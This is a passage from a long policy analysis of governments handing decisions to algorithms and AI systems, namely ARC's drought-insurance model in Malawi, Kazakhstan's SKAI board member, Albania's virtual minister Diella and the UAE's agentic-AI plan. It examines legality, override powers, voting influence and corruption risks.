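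The payment was in effect an override, because people replaced the model's result in one case after the season had ended. They amended the policy, the document that delegates the payout decision to the model, and then let the formula set the new amount. This left less room for bargaining over the sum than the minister's remark suggests. The more political choices were whether to reopen the case and which assumptions to change. According to Reeves, ARC's own analysts had also questioned how the model handled soil, sowing dates and heat, but ARC said the parties had agreed to change only the crop. Correcting the other assumptions could have led to a different payment.

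Theories about making overrides difficult suggest that requiring unanimous approval should discourage frivolous changes. In Malawi, though, much of the burden fell on hungry people, who had no vote and waited months for help.

Germany, one of ARC Ltd's funders, said publicly in early November 2016 that the case must not become a precedent for negotiating payouts when the agreed conditions had not been met. Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues (2024), in *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity*, nonetheless found that the model's poor performance in Mauritania had encouraged a belief there that payouts are negotiable. They also listed "negotiated" payments among the reasons why aid arrived late.

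### ActionAid's criticism and ARC's reply

ActionAid argued that governments should not buy this insurance. Reeves called the model a "black box" and objected that ARC had no procedure for reviewing a refusal to pay and no reserve fund for droughts the model missed. Insurers usually dislike such funds because the funds weaken the link between the index and the payout. Reeves thought this was a poor reason not to have one in a scheme meant to help people in poverty.

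ARC replied that ActionAid had judged it on one season in one country. It called Africa RiskView the most transparent model in use for parametric insurance and pointed out that member states can use the software. The reply does not fully answer the objection, because a government can inspect a formula and still fail to notice that one assumption about maize could decide the result.

The evidence supports ActionAid's claim that ARC had no predetermined process for reviewing payout decisions, and ARC confirmed this to Reeves. e-Pact, which was not campaigning on the issue, found that ARC also lacked a plain-English policy on basis risk and did not check conditions on the ground before deciding on a payout.

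The dispute over value for money is harder to settle. Five years of Malawi's premiums would have cost about $24 million, and Reeves thought the country could easily get back only the $8.1 million. One payout is too little evidence for that forecast. Clarke and Hill made a stronger argument in a cost-benefit study that ARC itself had requested. They concluded that insurance is the wrong tool for losses expected at least once every five years, and recommended covering these from the ordinary budget. All of ARC's early policies covered droughts of about that frequency.

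ARC answered that governments with large deficits cannot realistically save for a bad year, and that pooling their risks roughly halves the cost of insurance. Both points may be true, but they do not show that frequent droughts are worth insuring against. e-Pact observed that politicians have their own reason to prefer policies that cover frequent droughts, because a payout every few years is more likely to arrive before the next election.

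### What has changed since

Malawi did not renew its policy for the following season because officials were angry about the delay and expected good rain. The country later returned with separate policies for four regions. These address a problem with drought cover Malawi had bought earlier, which was based on a national average and never paid because good rain in one region cancelled out drought in another. The Royal Gazette's *Malawi benefits from payout for African risks* (2022) reported an expected payout of more than $14.2 million that June. Malawi received a further $11.2 million in 2024 after an El Niño drought, according to the African Development Bank.

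After 2016, ARC also began taking extra steps to verify each country's inputs, and its specialists decided that the model should account for temperature. Ward and colleagues report that the version for Malawi improved substantially, but they still supported an earlier call for a fundamental review of the drought model by outside experts. They wanted the review to consider other models where Africa RiskView does not fit.

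Oxford Policy Management (2025), which runs the long-term evaluation, notes that ARC now has principles and processes for basis risk, such as when the model misses a drought, but that these cases still slow payouts significantly. Among 16 drought payouts that Ward and colleagues analysed, the median time from the end of the season to payment was 116 days, or 68 days excluding countries that had basis-risk cases. ARC's target is to pay within 30 days of the trigger.

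Slow approval of spending plans also caused delays, and governments added more after the money arrived. Even if nobody can negotiate the model's result, it does little to speed up aid when officials are slow before or after it. Of five responses the evaluators studied closely, only one reached people faster than traditional aid had in comparable crises. African Risk Capacity's *ARC Management Response/Action Plan* (2024) followed the evaluation, but *ARC to 'draw lessons' after Ghana payout takes seven months* (Gale and Delaney, 2026) reported that money from a 2025 payout was also distributed slowly.

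Ward and colleagues recommend a standard, faster process for basis-risk cases. Checking every result on the ground would bring back the inspections that parametric insurance is meant to avoid, so ARC needs a rule for when to review a result. For example, it could reopen a case whenever the national assessment is more than ten times the model's estimate. Malawi's case would have far exceeded that threshold. A government might inflate its assessment to get a review, but it would have to exaggerate enormously, and the review could still confirm the model's result.

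### Forecast triggers at the United Nations

The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, uses triggers to send aid before a disaster does most of its damage. In this *anticipatory action*, aid agencies agree in advance on a forecast threshold, a plan and a source of money, often the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator manages that fund and could in principle hold back a release, so the trigger is closer to a standing promise than to an insurance debt. If a crisis doesn't set off the trigger, the coordinator can also make an ordinary emergency grant without anyone having to amend a contract.

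ARC has adopted a version of the same idea. With OCHA's support, it designed a policy for Malawi and Zambia that pays when forecasts predict a drought. The Feinstein International Center's *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity* assesses this policy. For the 2024–25 season, Malawi received $311,037 from its anticipatory policy and about $3.07 million from its ordinary one, according to Artemis' *ARC pays out $3.3m as Malawi's parametric drought insurance triggers*. Because this is insurance, a payout does not depend on the coordinator's discretion. A government may be paid for a drought that never comes, since the policy pays on a forecast. Supporters of early action accept some of these false alarms because help does more good if it arrives before families sell their animals.

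## A vote on a state fund's board: SKAI in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's government has given an AI system, SKAI (short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), one of the eight seats on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds many of the country's largest state companies. SKAI shares decisions with the other board members, whereas African Risk Capacity's model sets the size of a payout by itself.

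### The fund and its new member

The government created Samruk-Kazyna in 2008 and is its only shareholder. The fund owns the national railway and large companies in oil and gas, mining, energy and telecommunications. Its assets are worth $96 billion, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). The prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chairs the board, which supervises the fund's managers and decides on large borrowings and on buying or selling stakes of 10 per cent or more in other companies.

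SKAI joined the board of Samruk-Kazyna on 26 September 2025. *First in the Region* (2025), the fund's announcement, describes it as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. Within a week of the appointment, the fund presented SKAI to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum.

SKAI is built on Alem LLM, a Kazakh large language model. It runs in a closed system on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies, so that board papers do not leave the country. The documents it was given include the board's decisions since 2008, the fund's internal rules and outside regulations. The government's accounts mention both "training" SKAI and "uploading" documents to it. The difference matters because a model can usually identify the documents behind an answer only if it looked them up when answering.

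SKAI took part in its first meeting in October 2025. According to the official account, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI provided figures showing that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75 per cent in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. The account also gives 414 contracts with 516 producers for the earlier period. That would mean fewer contracts than producers, so one of the numbers is probably wrong, though the mistake could be the press office's rather than SKAI's. The account mentions no vote by SKAI.

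Samruk-Kazyna's annual report for 2025 (*Board of Directors and its Committees*) records that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after it joined. The report does not show how SKAI voted, and no other public source appears to.

The fund has also not explained how SKAI receives the papers for a meeting or casts its vote. This matters because the board does most of its business by absentee ballot, where members send in their votes instead of meeting in person. Only five of its 21 meetings in 2025 were in person. At least one of SKAI's six meetings must therefore have been held by absentee ballot, and somebody presumably had to submit SKAI's ballot.

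SKAI also had no seat on the audit committee or the nomination and remuneration committee at the end of 2025. These committees examine matters in detail before the board votes, so SKAI had no formal part in much of the work that shapes its decisions.

### Whether the law allows it

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies governs boards like this one. In the English translation on Adilet, the state's database of legislation, Article 54 reads: "An individual only may be a member of the board of directors." It also forbids directors to transfer their functions to anyone else.

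When the Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders questioned the appointment, the fund relied on its separate statute. Article 8 provides that the board consists of a chair and members elected by the sole shareholder. The fund seems to argue that the government, as sole shareholder, may therefore elect any member it chooses, including an AI system.

Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, an analysis for the law firm Unicase, finds the fund's reading unconvincing. Article 8 covers who elects the directors but not who is eligible. The fund's statute applies general company law wherever it has no rule of its own, and it has no rule on eligibility. If the fund's reading were right, the government might also be able to put a company on the board, which Kazakhstan's general company law does not permit.

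Ospanov's argument is stronger on the text of the law. The fund's own sustainability report weakens the fund's case, since Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* describes the criteria for choosing directors as following the joint-stock company law. The fund's charter and board regulations also set out those criteria, but a charter cannot normally waive a statutory requirement.

The ban on transferring functions creates a second difficulty because SKAI cannot sign a ballot or collect its own papers. People have to do these things for it, and Ospanov notes that a court might regard their help as delegation. It is also unclear whether SKAI's ballot counts towards the quorum, the minimum number of votes needed for a valid absentee decision.

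Few people can bring such a case. Under the company law, a shareholder may challenge an unlawful board decision, as may a director who missed the meeting or voted against it. The fund's only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI and can dismiss any director who sues. Ospanov still advises investors who do business with the fund to get a written promise of compensation in case a court strikes down a decision in which SKAI took part.

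### A full vote or a form of advice

The fund's documents describe SKAI in different ways. The launch announcement calls it a member with voting rights, and the attendance table lists it beside the human directors. But the annual report also mentions AI that prepares "recommendations to support decision-making", and the fund's statement on its governance code, Samruk-Kazyna's *Information on Compliance/Non-Compliance with the Code of Corporate Governance*, refers only to an AI-based "system" in use since September 2025. A draft prospectus for the state railway's planned Hong Kong share listing, HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis".

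If the launch announcement is accurate, SKAI's vote counts the same as any other member's, and the majority's decision binds the fund's managers. SKAI then shares a decision right with the other members but cannot decide anything alone. They can outvote it, so nobody needs a separate power to override it.

The government could easily remove SKAI, because it can end any director's term early by a single decision, and it often does. It removed Kanat Sharlapayev, an aide to the president, the day before SKAI joined. Yerbolat Dossayev, a deputy head of the president's administration, joined in December 2025 and had left by the end of March. SKAI therefore has none of the protection from dismissal that central-bank laws give a governor. The government could also leave SKAI on the board and change its instructions, which would attract less notice than a dismissal.

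Some of the fund's other rules are hard to apply to software. Directors must declare conflicts of interest and may not vote where they have one. SKAI has none of the usual conflicts, such as shareholdings or relatives in business, but it runs on Kazakhtelecom's computers, and the board may have to decide matters that affect that company. A human director who depended on Kazakhtelecom for an office and staff would be expected to declare it. The fund's managers probably maintain SKAI, which would be a more serious conflict because the board's job is to supervise them.

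Directors serve for up to three years, and re-election depends on a satisfactory performance review. The board's last published review, a questionnaire, covered 2024, before SKAI joined. It is unclear how anyone would review SKAI without a record of its votes.

Responsibility for a bad vote is also uncertain. Ospanov points out that SKAI has no legal personality, so it cannot be held liable. Responsibility could fall on the human directors, the people who operate SKAI or the government that appointed it, but no published rule divides it among them. The problem partly predates SKAI. In its review of Kazakhstan's state-owned companies, the OECD found no clear definition of who is liable when civil servants sit on their boards.

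### An independent member whom the fund does not count

An independent director has no ties to the company or its owner that could affect their judgement. The fund announced SKAI as independent, and Ospanov reports that it did the same in its notice to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange. But the sustainability report lists SKAI only as a member. The four independent directors it counts among the eight members are all people: Wong Heang Fine, Mohamed Jameel Al Ramahi, Bolat Zhamishev and Luca Sutera.

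The fund has advertised SKAI's independence but does not count it among its independent directors. It did not need SKAI to meet the legal minimum of 30 per cent independent directors, or three out of eight. Counting SKAI as a fifth would bring the share to 62.5 per cent, slightly above the 60 per cent ceiling that the fund's governance code recommends, though that may not be why the fund leaves it out.

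### How much one vote is worth

The board decides by simple majority, so with all eight members voting, a proposal needs five votes. SKAI's vote changes the result only if exactly four of the other seven members are in favour. If each of those seven voted by coin toss, this would happen in 35 of the 128 (2⁷) equally likely voting patterns, or about 27 per cent of the time.

The figure is lower if the chair breaks ties. SKAI then matters in two situations:

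- The chair is in favour along with exactly two of the other six. SKAI's support produces a 4–4 tie, which the chair breaks in favour.
- The chair is against, but exactly four of the other six are in favour. SKAI's support gives them the fifth vote they need to defeat the chair.

Each situation covers 15 patterns, so SKAI's vote is decisive in 30 of 128 cases, or 23 per cent. The chair's vote is decisive in 55 per cent.

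Real directors do not vote at random. The prime minister, an aide to the president and the fund's chief executive are three of the seven directors, and they are likely to vote together. The government also chose the four independent directors and can remove them. The OECD found political interference common in Kazakhstan's state companies, and was told that independent directors on their boards are still advised to vote with the majority. Officials have also agreed on most proposals before they reach a board. The table shows how quickly SKAI's influence shrinks under more realistic assumptions.

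| How the other seven vote | SKAI decisive if five votes are needed | SKAI decisive if the chair breaks ties |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at even odds | 27% | 23% |
| The three officials vote as a bloc, the four independents at even odds | 16% | 6% |
| Independently, each with a 90% chance of voting in favour | 2.3% | 1.1% |

The board considered 79 issues in 2025. Over a full year with that many issues, SKAI's vote would decide about 21 if it were decisive 27 per cent of the time, and about two if it were decisive 2.3 per cent of the time. If the officials vote as a bloc and the independents also nearly always agree, it could easily decide none.

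These percentages measure only the vote. SKAI may have more influence through its analysis if directors read it before they make up their minds, but it could have that influence as an adviser, without a seat. The prime minister's office or the fund's managers might also gain a second vote on any close question if they can shape SKAI's answers.

### Transparency or publicity

The fund and the government expect SKAI to make decisions better informed and corporate governance more transparent. The prime minister's office also says that its "accuracy and independence" reduce the influence of human factors. Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, called SKAI's appointment "a quantum leap".

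A system that draws on every board paper since 2008 could be useful because it might flag things that directors who joined last year would overlook, such as a project that has missed the same deadline three times or a proposal that contradicts an earlier decision. The claim that SKAI is independent is weaker, because it works from what the board and the fund's managers wrote and decided. Its standard for a normal decision may therefore come largely from the people whose judgement it is supposed to balance.

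The news site Fergana asked at the time whether the appointment was "simply a publicity stunt". Some of the evidence supports that view. Like Diella, Albania's virtual minister, SKAI has a human face. It appears on screen at board meetings as a young woman in a jacket with Kazakh patterns, according to *Inside Kazakhstan's push to become a regional AI centre* (2026), an Al Jazeera report republished by the Dominican Republic Post. The other board members are all men. The report also describes AI as part of the country's new branding, and Tokayev declared 2026 the year of digitalisation and AI.

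The official account of SKAI's first board meeting named it in the headline. The account of a later meeting, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting* (2026), covers results for January to July 2026 and does not mention SKAI. The omission is weak evidence by itself, since the account does not mention the independent directors either.

The fund could easily answer the question by publishing how often SKAI voted against the majority and how often it voted against a proposal from the managers. If it never did either, its vote has changed nothing so far. If it did, its written reasons would show whether it had identified something the other members missed. Outsiders would also need to know whether SKAI recorded its vote before seeing the other members' votes, who can change its instructions, and who submits its absentee ballots. Some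 board papers are commercially sensitive, but the fund could publish them after a delay or let an outside auditor inspect them. An auditor could also give SKAI the same papers several times and check whether it votes the same way.

### The position in late 2026

SKAI apparently still has its seat. The fund listed it on the board in the spring of 2026, and Al Jazeera described it as a member that September. The fund now also uses the SKAI name for a wider set of assistants in areas such as procurement, finance and personnel. It aims to take up to 70 per cent of decisions with AI support within two years, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*. Such support involves no vote, but it could affect far more decisions than one board seat does.

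On 1 December 2026 the government replaced Zhakupov with Zhenis Kassymbek, a former mayor of Astana. Kemelova reports that Tokayev criticised the fund at a meeting that day for bureaucracy, corruption and ineffective boards of directors. He also objected that the fund writes its own procurement rules, makes the purchases and checks its own compliance. The government has a month to prepare reforms, which could settle whether SKAI is a director or an adviser.

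## A virtual minister for public tenders: Diella in Albania

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and take over decisions on public tenders, the competitions in which firms bid for government contracts. By late 2026 officials were still making those decisions, and the government said they would continue to. Diella so far has a title but no known power over any tender, unlike SKAI in Kazakhstan, which has at least a formal vote.

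### From chatbot to cabinet

Diella, whose name means "sun", started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft cooperated. According to the Albanian Government, Diella had registered 972,000 interactions by September, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal. Using a seal to show that a document is genuine is a very different task from choosing between two construction firms.

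Press reports of Rama's announcement differ on what Diella was to do. bne IntelliNews reported in *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025) that Diella would "oversee all public procurement", a role that could leave every decision with officials. Dawn (2025) reported a promise that Diella would make all decisions on tenders and that tenders would become "100-percent corruption-free". The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Albania Appoints AI 'Minister' Diella to Run Public Tenders*, added that decisions would move from the ministries to the AI step by step.

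Rama had reason to want a dramatic remedy, because Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and corruption is one of the main obstacles. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper for the European Movement Albania, cites a count of 30 former high officials prosecuted in corruption cases and 10 convicted. A few weeks after the announcement, prosecutors indicted the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku. They alleged that she had manipulated the procurement of a €190 million road tunnel (International IDEA, *Albania*, 2025).

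### A decree that appointed only people

On 12 September 2025 President Bajram Begaj signed the decree that made Rama prime minister again. Article 2 gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", quoted in DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Three days later Begaj appointed the 16 members of the cabinet, and Diella was not among them. His office said Article 2 assigned the prime minister a specific function that the winning party had proposed, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?* When journalists asked Begaj whether this violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reported.

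The government's website is less precise. One page calls Diella "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence", while the Albanian Government notice on the swearing-in ceremony describes Rama as responsible for a virtual *ministry*.

DW reports that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, someone who can deliberate, vote and answer for the result. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister therefore "has no basis in Albania's constitution". This is a good argument against the title of minister, but it has less force against Begaj's decree, whose wording does not appoint Diella to the Council and so gives it none of a minister's powers.

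The opposition attacked the decree anyway for giving Rama direct charge of a virtual ministry. Gazmend Bardhi of the Democratic Party said the prime minister's "buffoonery" could not become a legal act of the state, India TV reported. Opposition parties were preparing a constitutional challenge, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*. It is unclear whether they filed one, and there seems to have been no ruling on the decree.

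In a different case that did reach court, the actor Anila Bisha sued the government for using her face and voice for the avatar without her consent (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). The government denies misusing her likeness. If Bisha wins, the avatar may need a new face, but the suit does not concern Diella's authority.

Parliament barely discussed the matter. On 18 September Rama presented a video in which the avatar, in traditional dress, said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Fortune reports that the opposition boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. The vote gave the government a mandate to try the programme but did not settle whose decision a procurement officer should follow.

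Rama later described a much smaller role for Diella. According to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*, he said, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" In this account, the system processes data quickly and gives immediate answers. This matched DW's finding in October 2025 that Diella was still answering simple questions on e-Albania. The government had published nothing about Diella's training data, its code or the people supervising it. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, called it "just a chatbot". Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, thought the avatar's real use was political, because the opposition had spent its time on Diella instead of on the government's legitimacy.

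### The investigation of the agency that built it

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, known as SPAK, took action against eight people in a case about AKSHI's own tenders. They included the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Both were placed under house arrest.

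The prosecutors are examining 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) sets out what they allege:

- Officials chose the winners in advance and inflated the value of the tenders.
- Millions of euros went to companies linked to two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj.
- Members of the group threatened or attacked competitors who challenged a tender, and held one businessman against his will to make him drop his complaint.

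The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, also reports an allegation of kickbacks that included cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises the network's reporting.

None of this is a finding of guilt. French police arrested Beqiraj in July 2026 and Albanian police arrested Agasi in August, but IntelliNews reported that month that the two officials faced charges and had not yet been indicted. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, and an appeal court then overturned part of what prosecutors had requested. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that by November the High Court had replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report twice a month, and that she was still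 under investigation. A former deputy prime minister has made wider accusations about Agasi and Rama. Tirana Times notes that these are separate from the prosecutors' case, which has not established them.

AKSHI runs e-Albania and much of the state's other digital infrastructure, and Tirana Times describes it as an office under the prime minister's authority. The case matters because, if the allegations are true, the people who controlled the government's computers were already selling tenders. Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders, so the case is no evidence that anyone bought Diella corruptly or that it works badly. Koha reported that Rama, when asked about the investigation, said "we have to wait and see".

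### The purchasing model of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new model for buying goods and services. The presentation included a video message from Diella (24 Orë, *Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Karçanaj reported to the prosecutors the same day (Top Channel, *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK*, 2026).

A specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator, now offers to plan and run tenders for ministries and other institutions, with advice from UNOPS, the UN's procurement agency. The government also wants a new electronic procurement system with AI in every part. In his speech, which the Media and Information Agency published as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids would all come "under Diella's oversight". In its introduction to the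 speech, the agency says that humans will still make the decisions. Rama also said that work on the system was only about to begin.

When a hospital wants to buy ten ambulances, somebody first describes the vehicles and sets a maximum price. Firms then bid, and somebody checks and scores the bids. The hospital awards the contract, and a losing firm may complain. Under the larger version of Rama's 2025 promise, AI would make the decisions at all of these stages. There is no public sign that it was running any of them by late 2026.

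| Stage | Practice in late 2026 | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Officials write it | AI helps to draft it, under Diella's oversight |
| Price ceiling | Officials calculate it | Officials remain responsible, under Diella's oversight |
| Bids | Each firm collects its own certificates | Diella draws a firm's details from more than 40 public registers |
| Evaluation | Officials check and score the bids | Algorithms assist, under Diella's oversight |
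| Award | Officials decide | Officials decide |
| Complaint | People review it | AI may pause and restart the tender, and losing firms can inspect the record |

Part of the virtual minister's legal basis comes from amendments Albania made to its procurement law in 2024, before it had a virtual minister. According to Brojka, the amendments foresee using AI to help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions and other online purchasing, pause or restart a tender after a complaint, and monitor whether a contractor delivers. Brojka's list does not include choosing the winner, except perhaps where an electronic auction ranks bids by a formula. Brojka found no rule on how the state would monitor such a system or which institution would be liable for its errors.

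The government has given two start dates. Delina Ibrahimaj, the economy minister, said that AI would enter procurement by the autumn of "next year", according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. That notice is undated, so she could have meant 2026 or 2027. On 7 October 2026, Abc News reported in *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* that she had said use would begin "within the autumn", which would mean 2026. Rama's remark in November suggests that the full system is more likely to start in 2027, though a smaller tool could come earlier.

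Rama said a second assistant, "Gjoni", would appear soon and handle a series of procurement processes, but he did not explain how its work would differ from Diella's. He hoped that once Diella and Gjoni were "much more in command of the process", people would believe that winners had deserved to win, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*.

### How much of the delegation is left

Suppose Diella flags the hospital's specification as unfair and the procurement officer disagrees. If humans still make the decisions, the officer may publish the specification anyway, so Diella would be an adviser with no decision right.

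"Oversight" could also have a stronger sense, in which Diella has a veto. This would be the case if the software blocked publication of the tender until Diella had cleared the specification, and the officer would then need an override to publish without that clearance. The government has not explained which sense it intends. Its assurance about human decisions suggests the weaker one, while Rama's description of Diella and Gjoni as being in command suggests the stronger.

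None of the legal texts settles this. Article 2 of the decree gives a job to Rama but no duties or powers to Diella. The 2024 amendments permit AI at certain stages but do not specify what officials must do with its answers. In November 2026 Rama said that the government had just approved another procurement bill, but he described it as completing Albania's alignment with EU law, not as a transfer of power.

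Even the identity of the system is uncertain. Brojka understood from enquiries that AKSHI would buy a separate AI system for procurement, though the agency had not answered a request for information. In November, Rama named Diella as the system that would do the work. "Diella" may become a label for several products from different suppliers, in which case an auditor would need to know which of them had assessed the ambulances.

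The prime minister could presumably suspend Diella with an instruction, because he is responsible for its functioning and has authority over the agency that runs it. Diella is therefore not insulated from politicians. If it were given a veto and blocked a contract that a minister wanted, the minister's colleagues would control both the veto and the people who maintain Diella.

### The government's figures

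In his speech, Rama also defended the tenders that people already run. Direct negotiation without competition fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012, before his party took office, to 2.4 per cent in 2025. In 2025, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3 per cent in the EU. Small and medium-sized firms won 93 per cent of Albanian contracts, compared with 46 per cent in the EU. SIGMA, a joint programme of the EU and the OECD that assesses public administration, gave Albania's procurement 81 points out of 100, the best score in the region.

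If the figures are right, the fall in direct negotiation is an improvement that critics who describe Albanian procurement as a private club should take into account. But percentages of procedures may not show where the money goes, because a motorway contract counts the same as an order of office chairs. The share won by small firms is also weak evidence, because a favoured company can be small and, as Rama conceded, the EU's economy has a different structure.

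A rigged tender also looks competitive in these statistics if a second firm submits a bid it expects to lose. Prosecutors allege that AKSHI tenders had winners chosen in advance, which counting bidders would not necessarily expose. Profit may be a better signal. Tirana Times reports that companies that won AKSHI contracts tended to have very high net profit margins. High margins can have innocent causes, but an auditor with limited time could sensibly start with them.

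All of these figures describe tenders run by officials, so they cannot show that AI reduces corruption. If anything, they suggest that ordinary reforms, such as requiring competition, had already reduced corruption considerably.

### Which bribes automation would prevent

The system would remove some opportunities for bribery. If it takes a firm's tax and licence details from public registers, an official can no longer reject the firm over a missing certificate or demand a bribe to overlook one. A procurement expert Brojka interviewed thought AI could limit outside influence on the review of bids. It could also replace vague grades such as "sufficient" with numbers, which are harder to manipulate in a friend's favour. The expert saw AI as useful for checking deadlines and statistics in a contractor's work, but wanted people to judge the quality.

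A firm that cannot bribe the evaluator may instead bribe whoever sets the criteria. Suppose two firms bid for the hospital's ambulances. Firm A asks €900,000 and scores 70 out of 100 for quality. Firm B, which has a friend in the purchasing office, asks €980,000 and scores 85. The lowest price gets 100 points and a higher price gets proportionally fewer, so B gets 91.8 points for price. The total depends on the weights:

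| Weight of price | Weight of quality | Firm A's total | Firm B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 91.0 | 89.8 |
| 60% | 40% | 88.0 | 89.1 |

B wins whenever price counts for less than about 65 per cent of the score. An incorruptible machine would calculate both rows correctly and still give B the contract in the second. The scores would look normal to anyone who checked them afterwards, because there are good reasons to care about the quality of an ambulance. The friend could get the same result by specifying a wheelbase that only B's vehicles have.

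Diella's planned oversight of specifications and ceilings is meant to address this problem, and it could help. A program that has processed thousands of tenders might detect that no others ask for that wheelbase. But it would learn what is normal from past tenders, and Brojka warns that a model trained on corruptly awarded contracts will favour the same bidders and make the result look legitimate. Brojka proposes removing problematic tenders from the training data, but this would leave in the fraudulent ones that nobody has caught.

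The registers would become a target too. At present a firm brings its own certificate to prove it has paid its taxes. Once the system relies on the register, a clerk can exclude a bidder's competitor by entering a false tax debt the day before the deadline, and the competitor may not find out in time.

Centralisation also changes how much a bribe can influence. Corrupting one hospital's evaluator affects one purchase of ambulances, but corrupting the person who maintains a national scoring template could affect every institution that uses it. There would be fewer such people to watch, but each would be worth much more to a criminal group, as would the contractor that supplies the model. If AKSHI buys the procurement system, as Brojka expects, that tender will also be worth rigging.

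Threats are even harder for software to deal with. The prosecutors say some of AKSHI's competitors dropped their complaints out of fear. A system that automatically restarts a tender when a complaint ends could treat such a withdrawal like any other, and the contract would go ahead sooner. An official might at least wonder why a firm had dropped a strong case. AKSHI also ran some of the suspect tenders under state-secrecy rules, and the government has not explained whether the new system's records would cover such purchases.

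The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but IntelliNews found in August 2026 that the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. A log of the scores would be of little use in auditing the ambulance tender, because an auditor would want to know who changed the weight of price from 70 to 60 per cent, when, and whether that person already knew which firms would bid.

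## Half of federal services run by AI agents: the United Arab Emirates

On 23 April 2026 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a plan to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The plan could affect anything from passport renewals to tax audits, whereas Albania's covers only public tenders. The government has published targets and deadlines but has said much less about which decisions an official must still make.

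### Who is in charge

The plan covers the federal level of government, but the UAE's seven emirates run many services themselves. Abu Dhabi's app offers more than 1,200 services and Dubai's more than 380, according to Bin Bishr's *Mira is a milestone* (2026).

Two official announcements from the Dubai Media Office set out the chain of authority: *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* (April) and *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* (May).

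- The president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, ordered the change. The Cabinet, under the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, approves the framework and the list of services.
- Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a deputy prime minister, oversees the programme.
- Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs a taskforce that carries it out.
- In each ministry or federal body, a team led by the minister or head puts agents to work.

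Al Gergawi also chairs the project's executive committee, according to Saseendran's (2026) *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*, and its national committee, according to TradeArabia's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. It is unclear how the taskforce and the two committees differ, and they may overlap heavily.

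The Cabinet therefore delegates authority through a series of decisions. It can change these at its next meeting, so nothing prevents the politicians at the top from overriding the agents. A single minister may be able to correct or suspend an agent in her own ministry, but she cannot opt out of the programme.

### What the agents have taken over so far

In May the Cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase, grouped into services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. The announcement does not include the decisions that agents would make within each category.

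The government launched its first agents after a national retreat the same month. Fast Company Middle East reported that they work in tax auditing, procurement, technical support and "customer happiness". The government does not seem to have published how many cases they have handled or how often staff correct them. It is hard to tell from the agents' job titles how much authority they have. A tax-audit agent might only flag unusual returns for an inspector, or it might open an audit by itself.

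Officials from 50 federal bodies then met to map the services that agents could take on, according to Zawya. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* reports that each body had to find a service or process it could redesign and launch within a 90-day cycle.

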